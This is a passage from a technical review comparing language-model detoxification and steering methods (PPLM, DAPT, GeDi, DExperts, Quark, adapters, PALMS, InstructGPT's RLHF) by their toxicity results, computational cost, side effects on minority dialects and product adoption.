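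PPLM was so slow that Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt. They label all their results as based on 25, but their method description and appendix give 10 for PPLM. With fewer continuations, the most toxic one is usually less toxic. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, the unmodified GPT-2 would have scored 0.23 with 10 continuations instead of 0.48 with 25. The number of continuations would hardly matter if all the toxic text came from prompts that nearly always produce it.

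By the same reasoning, PPLM's result for 25 continuations would be between 0.17 and 0.37. DAPT's 0.23 falls within that range, so it's unclear which method was better.

The sampling method probably favored PPLM as well. PPLM drew only from the ten most likely tokens, so it could not pick a swearword that had a probability of 0.5% and ranked fortieth, as such a word might. DAPT used nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%, and that set can contain hundreds of tokens when the model is uncertain. Gehman and colleagues did not report how an unsteered GPT-2 would have done with only ten tokens to choose from. Model size mattered less, since the unmodified 124-million and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 both scored 0.47 on the non-toxic prompts in a direct comparison.

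To check that detoxification had not damaged GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues also measured how well the modified models predicted ordinary web text. DAPT raised perplexity only from 18.0 to 18.6, but they report no figure for PPLM, so there is no measure of how it affected text quality in this test.

### PPLM has almost no effect in 2021

A year later, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with the same sampling method and number of continuations. The unmodified model scored 0.520 on the non-toxic prompts. DAPT reduced this to 0.360, but PPLM only to 0.518.

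Two other methods did better than both. GeDi, which Krause and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a smaller language model trained to write either toxic or non-toxic text depending on a label. For each candidate token, GeDi compares the token's probability under the two labels, uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the text is to be non-toxic with that token, and adjusts GPT-2's output probabilities accordingly. It reached 0.217, but the text's perplexity more than doubled.

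DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced, also changes the output probabilities. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million harmless online comments, which they call the expert, and another on about 160,000 toxic ones, the anti-expert. If p(w) is the original model's probability for a token, and p⁺(w) and p⁻(w) are the probabilities from the expert and anti-expert, the new probability is

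p̃(w) ∝ p(w) × (p⁺(w) / p⁻(w))^α

with α = 2. Take the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert considers "her" a likely next word. If its probability for "her" is 0.4 and the expert's is 0.2, the ratio is one half, and squaring it cuts the word's weight to a quarter. A word filter would never block "her", but here it leads toward violence.

DExperts reached 0.128, with about the same perplexity as PPLM. Two copies of the smallest GPT-2 were enough to steer the 774-million-parameter version to 0.118. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could use only through OpenAI's service, which returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. PPLM would not have worked on that model because it needs access to the activations.

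DExperts leaves the main model's weights unchanged but steers it with two fine-tuned language models, so its success doesn't clearly favor decoding-time methods over training. The fine-tuned models provided a more useful signal than the gradient of PPLM's small classifier. Using the fine-tuned expert by itself worked badly, scoring 0.464, because most of the benefit came from the contrast with the toxic model.

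### Why did PPLM fail in one test and not the other?

The number of continuations explains only part of the difference, because even the most unfavorable conversion of the 2020 result gives 0.37, not 0.518. The smaller set of prompts doesn't explain the rest, since the margin of error with 1,000 prompts is about three percentage points, far less than the gap between PPLM and DAPT.

The larger model and the wider choice of tokens are more plausible causes, but PPLM reduced toxicity under both conditions in a later test. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied it to a 1.4-billion-parameter model, also with nucleus sampling, and the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.25.

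The most likely remaining cause is the version of PPLM that Liu and colleagues used. The GPT-2 model they tested has activations with 1,280 numbers per token instead of 1,024, so they had to retrain the toxicity classifier. They used the original training data but do not report how accurate the new classifier was. They also had to find new settings, which they did by trying several step sizes and numbers of updates on only 20 prompts. They chose a step size of 0.20, ten times that of the 2020 test.

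PPLM's updates were clearly strong enough to change the text, because perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.6 even though toxicity hardly moved. This suggests that the updates pushed in a poor direction rather than too weakly. The pattern was similar in the same team's sentiment experiment, where steering toward positive text on neutral prompts raised the share of positive continuations only from 50.0% to 52.7%, while perplexity rose from 29 to 142. Liu and colleagues attribute the high perplexity to occasional texts that broke down completely. They had not searched for new settings for sentiment because of the computation required.

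The 2021 result therefore probably understates how well PPLM works, and the 2020 result probably overstates it. PPLM's sensitivity to settings is still a disadvantage. DAPT was also less effective on the larger model, but it worked in both tests without a comparable search for settings.

### Choosing among four texts works better than steering

The test by Welbl and colleagues is the best available evidence on how a well-tuned PPLM performs, because PPLM's first author, Sumanth Dathathri, had moved to DeepMind and was one of the test's main contributors. The team trained their own language model on web text and compared PPLM with two simpler methods.

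One method removed toxic documents before training. The strictest setting kept only documents with a Perspective score of at most 0.05, which left 22% of the original collection. The other method let the unmodified model write up to four continuations for each one it returned. A separate classifier scored them, and the system returned the first that scored as safe enough, or the least toxic of the four if none did. This classifier was fine-tuned on human-labeled comments so that Perspective wouldn't be used for both choosing and evaluating the continuations.

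| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Filtered training data | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Best of up to four | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM and best of up to four | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Filtered data and best of up to four | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three methods | 0.01 | 0.08 |

On non-toxic prompts, choosing among four texts left a fifth as many failures as PPLM did. Adding PPLM to the two simpler methods did not change the probability of toxicity when rounded to two decimal places.

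Choosing among several continuations works well when few of them are toxic, but it leaves many failures on toxic prompts. Suppose 10% of a prompt's continuations are toxic. The chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is then 93%. If a perfect classifier chooses each output from four continuations, an output is toxic only when all four are, which happens once in 10,000 cases. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 outputs falls to 0.25%. But if half of the continuations are toxic, all four are toxic in one case out of 16, and the chance over 25 outputs is still 80%.

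The comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because the two methods also used different classifiers. PPLM used a single layer on top of the language model's activations, while the other method used a complete BERT model trained for the purpose. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that choosing among ten continuations with PPLM's own classifier did poorly at reducing toxicity. They attribute the result to toxic prompts, for which GPT-2 rarely wrote anything harmless. The weaker classifier may also have contributed. In practice, though, a strong classifier is much easier to use for choosing than for steering, because a classifier that only chooses can read finished text and needs no connection to the language model's activations.

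### When low toxicity scores stop being informative

Because scores were already as low as 0.01, Welbl and colleagues doubted that further improvements meant anything. They asked people to rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters per text. The raters' average toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so detoxification did work. But the raters often disagreed with Perspective's scores above 0.75. When the model had been strongly detoxified, they considered most of the texts with such scores harmless.

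One would expect this from any imperfect classifier. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's texts are toxic, about four in five of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the share of toxic texts to 0.2%, only about one in seven is. Most of the remaining flags are then errors, and a method that lowers the score further may do so only by avoiding harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags.

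Some of those mistakes involve minorities. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Other mistakes come from the benchmark's 20-token limit, which can cut a harmless word down to "ass". Welbl and colleagues repeated the automatic test with texts of up to 100 tokens and removed incomplete sentences. PPLM then scored 0.22 on the non-toxic prompts and the best of up to four scored 0.02, so the ranking stayed the same.

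### The cost for text by and about minorities

Xu and colleagues tested whether detoxification makes a model worse at harmless language that toxicity classifiers tend to misjudge. They applied four methods to the 355-million-parameter GPT-2: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and choosing among ten generated texts. They used the same toxicity data and sampled from the 50 most probable tokens for every method. This is therefore the most even-handed of the early comparisons, though it measures side effects more than detoxification.

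Their test material included harmless tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and other harmless tweets that mention minorities. They measured how well each detoxified model could predict these tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. DAPT and GeDi also did disproportionate harm, and the harm grew with the strength of detoxification. The unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the equivalent White-Aligned English tweets, and with GeDi at a high strength the ratio approached 400.

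Xu and colleagues also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each variety of English, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the unmodified GPT-2. The workers found all four methods less toxic than GPT-2 but usually worse in quality, especially when the prompt was in African American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject after such prompts. DAPT was the only method the workers did not rate less fluent than GPT-2, which modestly favors fine-tuning.

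Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labeled data that all four methods depend on. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "Muslim" appear often in toxic comments, and a classifier learns to associate the words themselves with toxicity. DAPT then trains the model on text that contains less of this language, and PPLM steers away from it. Switching from one method to the other doesn't help if the labels stay the same.

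Welbl and colleagues found the same effect when they filtered the training data. The original model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, but after filtering it did worse on text about female actors. Filtering also worsened its predictions more for African American English than for White-Aligned English. With tweets as prompts, Perspective rated the filtered model's continuations as more toxic after African American English (0.22 against 0.14), but human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity for both.

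Perplexity can also hide this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts, it cannot raise the average loss per token on a document of n tokens by more than

−(1/n) × log ε

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If a filter rejected every text about women and accepted only 1% of what the model writes, the loss on a 100-token document would rise by at most 0.046, which is an increase of less than 5% in perplexity. The loss would look almost normal even though the system never returned a text about a woman.

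### Reinforcement learning takes the lead in 2022

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF. It samples texts from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights in small steps to make high-scoring texts more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model close to the original. Lu and colleagues scored the texts with Perspective's toxicity score instead of a network trained on human preferences.

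The other was their own method, Quark, which repeats the following steps:

1. The model continues the training prompts, and Perspective scores the results.
2. Quark sorts all texts collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups. It puts a special token in front of each text to show which group it belongs to.
3. The model trains on texts from all five groups, again with a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2.

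The model learns what text from each group looks like. To get harmless text, the user puts the token for the least toxic group before the prompt. Training only on the least toxic group reduced toxicity further, from 0.035 to 0.014 on the validation prompts, but the text became much more monotonous, with the share of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.79 to 0.43.

Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 prompts and tested on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues had used. They copied most of the results for the older methods from the earlier paper:

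| Method | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | Unmodified GPT-2 in the same measurement | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.45 | 28% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 31.21 | 25.45 | 23% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 25.45 | 136% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 25.45 | 27% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.27 | 11.31 | 26% |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.47 | 11.31 | 10% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that earlier methods sacrifice fluency and Quark doesn't, but their perplexity column mixes two sets of measurements. They report 11.31 for the unmodified GPT-2, while Liu and colleagues had measured 25.45 for the same model. Both teams used the largest GPT-2 to compute perplexity. Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from a different way of averaging. The values they copied from Liu and colleagues for PPLM, DAPT and DExperts therefore look almost three times as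 high as the baseline of 11.31. When each method is compared with the baseline from its own set of measurements, PPO raised perplexity about as much as these three methods did, and only Quark kept a clear advantage. This comparison is rough, because the two ways of measuring may not differ by a constant factor.

A more serious problem is that Perspective provided both the training reward for PPO and Quark and the final toxicity score. Those two methods could learn to avoid anything Perspective scores as toxic, including harmless sentences about minorities. DAPT had a weaker form of the same advantage, since its training documents were selected using Perspective. PPLM, GeDi and DExperts relied on comments that people had labeled. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases. They ran their queries in 2022, after Liu and colleagues had published their results.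 Jigsaw kept changing the service, so a different version may have scored the older methods.

The results carried over to other prompts, though toxicity was again measured with Perspective. On short-story openings that neither PPO nor Quark used in training, PPO scored 0.048 and Quark 0.018, compared with 0.363 for DAPT and 0.590 for PPLM.

Human raters saw smaller differences. They compared single continuations from Quark with those from each of the other methods. On the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts, they rated Quark less toxic than PPLM in 20% of pairs and more toxic in 8%. Quark and DAPT tied, with each rated less toxic in 12% of pairs, although their Perspective scores differed widely. Quark also tied with PPO.

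The gap in Perspective's scores may be real despite the tie with DAPT. If all prompts carried the same risk, DAPT's score of 0.360 would mean that about 1.8% of its continuations were toxic. Each comparison used at most 200 pairs, so the raters would have seen only about four toxic continuations from DAPT, too few to tell a model that is occasionally toxic from one that almost never is.

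## How much did steering slow a model down?

Dathathri and colleagues presented PPLM as a way to avoid the "significant cost of retraining" a language model. It does avoid retraining, but it makes every token slower to generate. In published tests on GPT-2, PPLM took between 50 and 270 times as long as the unsteered model. That is too slow for a chatbot or an autocomplete service, but companies also passed over steering methods that needed almost no extra computation.

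### Where the time goes

Without steering, GPT-2 generates each token with one forward pass, a single run through its layers from first to last. PPLM with a toxicity or sentiment classifier goes through ten rounds of updates per token. Each round takes two forward passes, one for the newest token and one for the blend that stands in for the next token. Backpropagation through both takes at least as much arithmetic again. Ten rounds therefore take at least as much computation as 40 forward passes, before PPLM makes its final prediction and compares it with that of the unmodified GPT-2. The rounds cannot run in parallel because each starts from the shift the previous one produced.

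Steering toward a topic with a word list should take much less computation, closer to eight passes in total, because it uses three rounds and no blend. All the timings below come from steering with a classifier.

PPLM also needs more memory. An ordinary forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but PPLM has to keep them for backpropagation until the round is over. PPLM also stores the shift and its gradient, each as large as the cache. For the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 and a text of 1,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 98 megabytes at two bytes per number. With the shift and gradient, the total is almost 300 megabytes per user, more than 40% of the size of the model's weights.

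This matters most when a company serves many users at once. A graphics processor spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so servers usually process many users' requests in one batch and fetch each weight once for all of them. PPLM makes batching harder because each user's cache needs its own shift, the extra memory reduces the number of users per batch, and users who want different attributes need different classifiers. When many conversations begin with the same instructions, a server can normally store the keys and values for those instructions once and reuse them. PPLM with a classifier changes them differently in every conversation, so each conversation needs its own copy.

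### Why the published figures differ

Gehman and colleagues reported 14 seconds per continuation with PPLM and 0.2 seconds with plain GPT-2. Liu and colleagues measured 25.39 seconds with PPLM and 0.094 seconds with GPT-2 for continuations of up to 20 tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured the time per token in texts of 256 tokens. The table gives the first two pairs in seconds per token, assuming every continuation had the full 20 tokens.

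| Test | Parameters of GPT-2 | Plain GPT-2 | PPLM | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | 124 million plain, 355 million with PPLM | 0.010 | 0.70 | 70 times |
| Liu and colleagues | 774 million | 0.0047 | 1.27 | 270 times |
| Krause and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 0.060 | 3.12 | 52 times |

The PPLM times grow roughly in proportion to model size, so they are consistent with one another. The disagreement comes from the times for plain GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues timed a plain model about a third the size of the one they steered, and used two types of graphics processor. They had also written a script that generated text for several prompts at once with plain GPT-2.

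Liu and colleagues ran everything on the same type of processor with the same model, but their time for plain GPT-2 is surprisingly short, a thirteenth of what Krause and colleagues measured for a model only twice as large. Different hardware may explain part of this, but Liu and colleagues probably also generated many continuations in parallel. If so, the two ratios describe different situations. PPLM would be about 50 times slower for one person generating one text at a time, which fits the count of passes above, and several hundred times slower on a busy server that batches its ordinary requests.

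At the speeds Krause and colleagues measured, a 100-token answer takes six seconds without steering and more than five minutes with PPLM. PPLM's best results also came from generating ten passages and keeping the best, which takes ten times as much computation as generating one.

PPLM's slowness also limited research on it. Gehman and colleagues generated 100,000 continuations with PPLM, which amounts to 16 days of computation at 14 seconds each. At that rate, the 2.5 million continuations they sampled from other models would have taken more than a year. Liu and colleagues needed about a week to generate 25,000 continuations with PPLM, which helps explain why they searched only briefly for settings.

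Methods that change only the output probabilities were much faster. GeDi needs only two passes through its smaller language model to score every possible next token, whereas an ordinary classifier must score each of the 50,257 candidates separately. Krause and colleagues measured GeDi at 0.095 seconds per token, which is 58% longer than plain GPT-2 took but more than 30 times faster than PPLM. In Liu and colleagues' test, GeDi took almost three times as long as plain GPT-2, partly because its guiding model was larger relative to the model it steered. DExperts took between two and three and a half times as long, depending on the size of its two fine-tuned models.

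### When does training become cheaper?

Training costs a fixed amount once, while steering adds a surcharge to every text. Training becomes cheaper once the number of texts exceeds

N = training cost / surcharge per text

The figures from Liu and colleagues allow a rough estimate for DAPT and PPLM on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They don't give DAPT's training time, but they do report that fine-tuning the same model on 92 million tokens of harmless comments took 14 hours and 35 minutes on one graphics processor. DAPT went through 63 million tokens three times. Assuming the same speed, this would take about 30 hours, or 109,000 seconds. The trained model then runs as fast as plain GPT-2, while PPLM adds 25.3 seconds to each continuation:

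N = 109,000 / 25.3 ≈ 4,300 continuations

At 20 tokens each, 4,300 continuations come to about 86,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The estimate leaves out selecting the training documents and any failed training runs. If these raised the compute needed for training tenfold, training would still take less compute than steering after 43,000 continuations. The break-even point should not change much for larger models, because training and steering both take more compute as the model grows.

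Suppose a service generates a million such continuations a day. Plain GPT-2 would need about one graphics processor at the speed Liu and colleagues measured, and PPLM would need almost 300 more.

Even a small slowdown adds up at this scale. The version of DExperts that uses the least compute needs about three hours of training and adds 0.092 seconds per continuation. By the same estimate, DAPT uses less total compute after about 1.1 million continuations, or just over one day of the assumed traffic. This compares only compute, and DExperts reduced toxicity much more than DAPT did.

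PPLM has the advantage when people want many different attributes and use each one rarely. DAPT needs a new training run for every attribute, so a writing tool that offered thousands of topics, most of them used for a few hundred texts each, would be cheaper to run with PPLM. A company that wants its model to be inoffensive in every conversation would find DAPT cheaper, because it needs one attribute all the time.

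### Turning steered text into training data

Madotto and colleagues accepted that PPLM was too slow for conversation and used it to generate training examples instead. They steered DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 that Microsoft had trained on 147 million Reddit conversations, toward six attributes: positive sentiment, negative sentiment, questions, sports, business, and science and technology. They used PPLM to generate replies with each attribute to openings from everyday conversations. For each attribute, they then trained a residual adapter, a small add-on to DialoGPT, to make the model predict those replies. They set aside a fifth of the openings for testing.

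An adapter sits on top of each layer and changes the layer's output o as follows:

o ← o + ReLU(LN(o) W₁) W₂

LN is layer normalization. The matrix W₁ compresses the result to a shorter vector, ReLU sets its negative entries to zero, and W₂ expands it to the original length. Training on examples of finished text adjusts only these two matrices in each layer, which add less than 1.5% to the number of parameters. While the model runs, an adapter adds a vector to the activations, as steering does. It computes that vector in a single forward pass, unlike PPLM.

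| | Plain DialoGPT | PPLM | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per token | not reported | 148.5 | 0.123 |
| Intended attribute, by independent classifiers | not comparable | 49.5% | 70.0% |
| Perplexity | 39.6 | 45.9 | 41.6 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The adapters were reportedly about 1,200 times faster than PPLM, but the PPLM figure of 148.5 seconds per token is doubtful. The DialoGPT model is about as large as the GPT-2 model that Gehman and colleagues steered at 0.7 seconds per token, and nothing in the method explains a difference of more than 200 times. Madotto and colleagues generated ten candidate replies and kept the one their classifier rated best. If 148.5 seconds was the time for all ten replies, at 20 tokens each, PPLM took 0.74 seconds per token, almost the same as Gehman and colleagues measured. Whatever the correct unit, the adapters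 removed the need to compute gradients during a conversation.

The adapters also controlled the replies better than PPLM did. In pairwise comparisons, human judges found that the adapters' replies had the intended attribute more often than PPLM's, and they saw no significant difference in how human the two sounded. The adapters outdid PPLM even though it had produced their training data. One plausible reason is that PPLM has to find a new shift for every token and sometimes fails, while an adapter learns what PPLM's successful replies have in common.

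The adapters' replies were less varied, however. The negative adapter relied on words such as "horrible" and "worst", and some replies repeated words, as in "so so bad". When the attribute did not fit easily into the conversation, replies could sound abrupt. Stock phrases are also easy for a classifier to recognize, which may have inflated the adapters' scores.

For a product, this approach gives up most of what distinguished PPLM from training, because the developers have to choose the attributes in advance, then generate examples and train for each one. They could just as well train on examples from people or another model.

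### Steering methods that cost almost nothing

PPLM's heavy computation is a good explanation for why nobody built a product on it, but most other activation-level methods add little computation. Adding a ready-made steering vector to the smallest GPT-2 takes 768 additions per token, while the forward pass takes roughly 250 million arithmetic operations. Geva and colleagues held the activities of ten neurons at a constant value, which requires no gradients and almost no extra computation. These changes also work easily with batching, since a server can add a different vector for each user in the same forward pass.

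Preparation can take a lot of computation, as when Subramani and colleagues searched for a vector for each sentence, but Geva and colleagues picked their neurons within minutes. Turner and colleagues later computed steering vectors by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. This takes only forward passes, so it works on any machine that can run the model.

Methods that needed little extra computation were also available early. OpenAI's sentiment neuron (2017) and Apple's expert units (2020) both work by setting a few activations to fixed values. If running costs had been the main obstacle, companies would have had good reason to develop these methods further, but as far as is publicly known, none based a product on them. Doubts about quality and reliability are a more likely reason, since the expert units had not been tested on toxicity and Geva and colleagues advised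 against using their own method without further work.

### Who could reach the activations?

Turner and colleagues note that activation-level steering needs access to the activations at the chosen layer, which APIs generally did not provide. OpenAI's API for GPT-3, for example, received a prompt and returned text and some token probabilities. Developers who used a model through an API could still write better prompts, filter the output or choose among several samples. They could also use methods such as GeDi, which needs only the token probabilities. Krause and colleagues published code for guiding GPT-3 with GeDi.

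OpenAI did not face this restriction because it had the weights and could read or change any activation. It could have let customers send a steering vector with their prompt. Lack of access therefore explains why customers did not steer GPT-3, but not why OpenAI chose a different method.

But it may have had an indirect effect through research. Outsiders could test steering only on models they could download. The PPLM experiments on GPT-2 used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2, while the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. A company choosing a method in 2021 or 2022 had little published evidence on how steering would work in a model as large as the one it wanted to sell.

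## Why was RLHF chosen for products?

OpenAI adopted RLHF to make GPT-3 follow customers' instructions. Reducing toxicity was a secondary goal, and toxicity fell only modestly. PPLM and similar methods steer text toward one attribute chosen in advance, such as a topic or a positive tone, while OpenAI's customers wanted many different things from the same model. In theory, RLHF and PPLM can target the same distribution of texts. OpenAI's published reasons for using RLHF include no objection to steering.

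### The first experiments on GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They wanted a method for tasks that lack both good example texts and a formula that measures success well. In one task, GPT-2 continued excerpts from books, and labelers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. A reward model, a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, learned to predict their choices. PPO then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

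After training on about 5,000 human choices, the model produced continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases. Training on 20,000 choices brought no further gain.

Ziegler and colleagues also ran the same algorithm with a different reward, the output of a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time. PPLM relies on such a classifier, so the result suggests that some of RLHF's advantage came from asking people what they liked, rather than from how the model was then changed. But the classifier was at a disadvantage because it had learned from product reviews and the task used books. The judges also came from the same labeling company as the people who supplied the training data, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that such judges can show only that the model learned what the labelers reward.

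Their summarization experiments illustrate this risk. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. OpenAI continued with summarization in 2020 because, according to its paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, it is hard to capture what makes a summary good without human input.

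### Changing GPT-3 with 80 examples

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI used ordinary fine-tuning to change how GPT-3 handled sensitive subjects. They picked eight categories, such as health, terrorism and human characteristics, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. They then drafted 80 questions, and a professional writer answered them. Seventy were about broad topics such as history and technology, and the other ten addressed categories in which GPT-3 had done badly. One of those ten was "What makes a person beautiful?", and the writer answered that standards of beauty differ between people and cultures.

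Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these answers. They then had each version answer 40 new questions three times. Perspective scored the new answers for toxicity, and people rated from 1 to 5 how well each one matched the intended position. The fine-tuned models did better than the originals on both measures, and the largest model improved the most. Training on well-written text explains only part of the drop in toxicity, since models fine-tuned on passages from books and Wikipedia scored between the original models and those fine-tuned on the answers.

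Thirty-four of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the examples led GPT-3 to draw on similar attitudes in its original training text. The 175-billion-parameter model also kept its other abilities, staying within one percentage point of the original on most benchmarks.

For comparison, Gehman and colleagues had used about 150,000 documents to make the much smaller GPT-2 less toxic. The two projects had different goals and tests, but the result with 80 examples showed that fine-tuning a very large model doesn't always require much data. Somebody still had to decide on the right answers in advance, which is impractical for a service whose customers can ask for anything.

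### InstructGPT's three steps

In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models, which are based on GPT-3, the default on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company's product used its research on alignment, which aims to make models do what people intend.

GPT-3 had learned to continue web text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 may start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

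Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the method. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers and took most of the prompts from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website. The training had three steps:

1. Labelers wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations. This step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.
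2. For 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from step 1 responded to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each response, and PPO adjusted the weights to raise the scores.

In step 2, every ranking yields a set of pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the better response in a pair, y₂ for the worse one and r for the reward model's score. The loss for one prompt with N pairs is

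loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where the sum runs over all pairs. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first response. If the better response scores two points higher, this probability is 0.88 and the pair contributes 0.13 to the sum before averaging. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the contribution rises to 2.13. Training therefore moves the scores apart in the order the labelers gave.

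The reward model predicted the preferences of its training labelers with 72.4% accuracy. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so much of the model's error may reflect disagreement among people.

In step 3, PPO maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / p(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, and p(y|x) is the probability under the model from step 1. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, the measure PPLM also uses to keep its predictions close to GPT-2's. The constant β sets how much a departure from the old model costs. Without this penalty, the model could move toward strange responses that the reward model had never seen and wrongly scores highly.

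The final version of InstructGPT was also trained on some of GPT-3's original training data during step 3, so that it would keep abilities the customers' prompts did not require.

### Large gains on instructions, small gains on toxicity

Labelers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table shows how often they preferred the largest InstructGPT to other models with 175 billion parameters.

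| InstructGPT compared with | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| The model after step 1 | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Many are tasks a computer can grade, such as classification, whereas about 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The comparison with the model after step 1 is the most relevant to RLHF because it shows that the reward model and PPO added a lot to what GPT-3 had learned from demonstrations.

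Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, and the models ranked in the same order on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The toxicity results were much weaker. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 on *RealToxicityPrompts*. Without that instruction, it was about as toxic as GPT-3 according to both Perspective and human raters. When the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, and Ouyang and colleagues had told their labelers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data. The model after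 step 1 was the least toxic of those tested, but raters liked its continuations least, possibly because they were very short or degenerate.

DExperts and PPLM, by contrast, try to reduce toxicity without the user's cooperation, and DExperts had done so very effectively on GPT-2. The results aren't directly comparable with InstructGPT's, but if OpenAI had only wanted to reduce toxicity, InstructGPT would have been an odd choice.

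Training InstructGPT with PPO on customers' prompts alone also lowered its scores on several benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax". Adding the original training data in step 3 reduced the losses and raised the model's score above GPT-3's on HellaSwag, but it still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well.

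RLHF took little compute compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. For the largest model, step 1 took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the pretraining compute. These figures exclude the labelers' pay. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, this kind of training was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

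### Which models did customers get?

The models that OpenAI's customers used in January 2022 were trained on the same human feedback data as the ones Ouyang and colleagues had tested, but with a "similar but slightly different training method", according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement. Many outsiders missed this and believed that RLHF had produced the deployed models. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected this belief.

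OpenAI later published the details, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had scored seven out of seven, a method it called FeedME. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), text-davinci-001 also came from FeedME. OpenAI used PPO and a reward model only for text-davinci-003, which it released on November 28, 2022.

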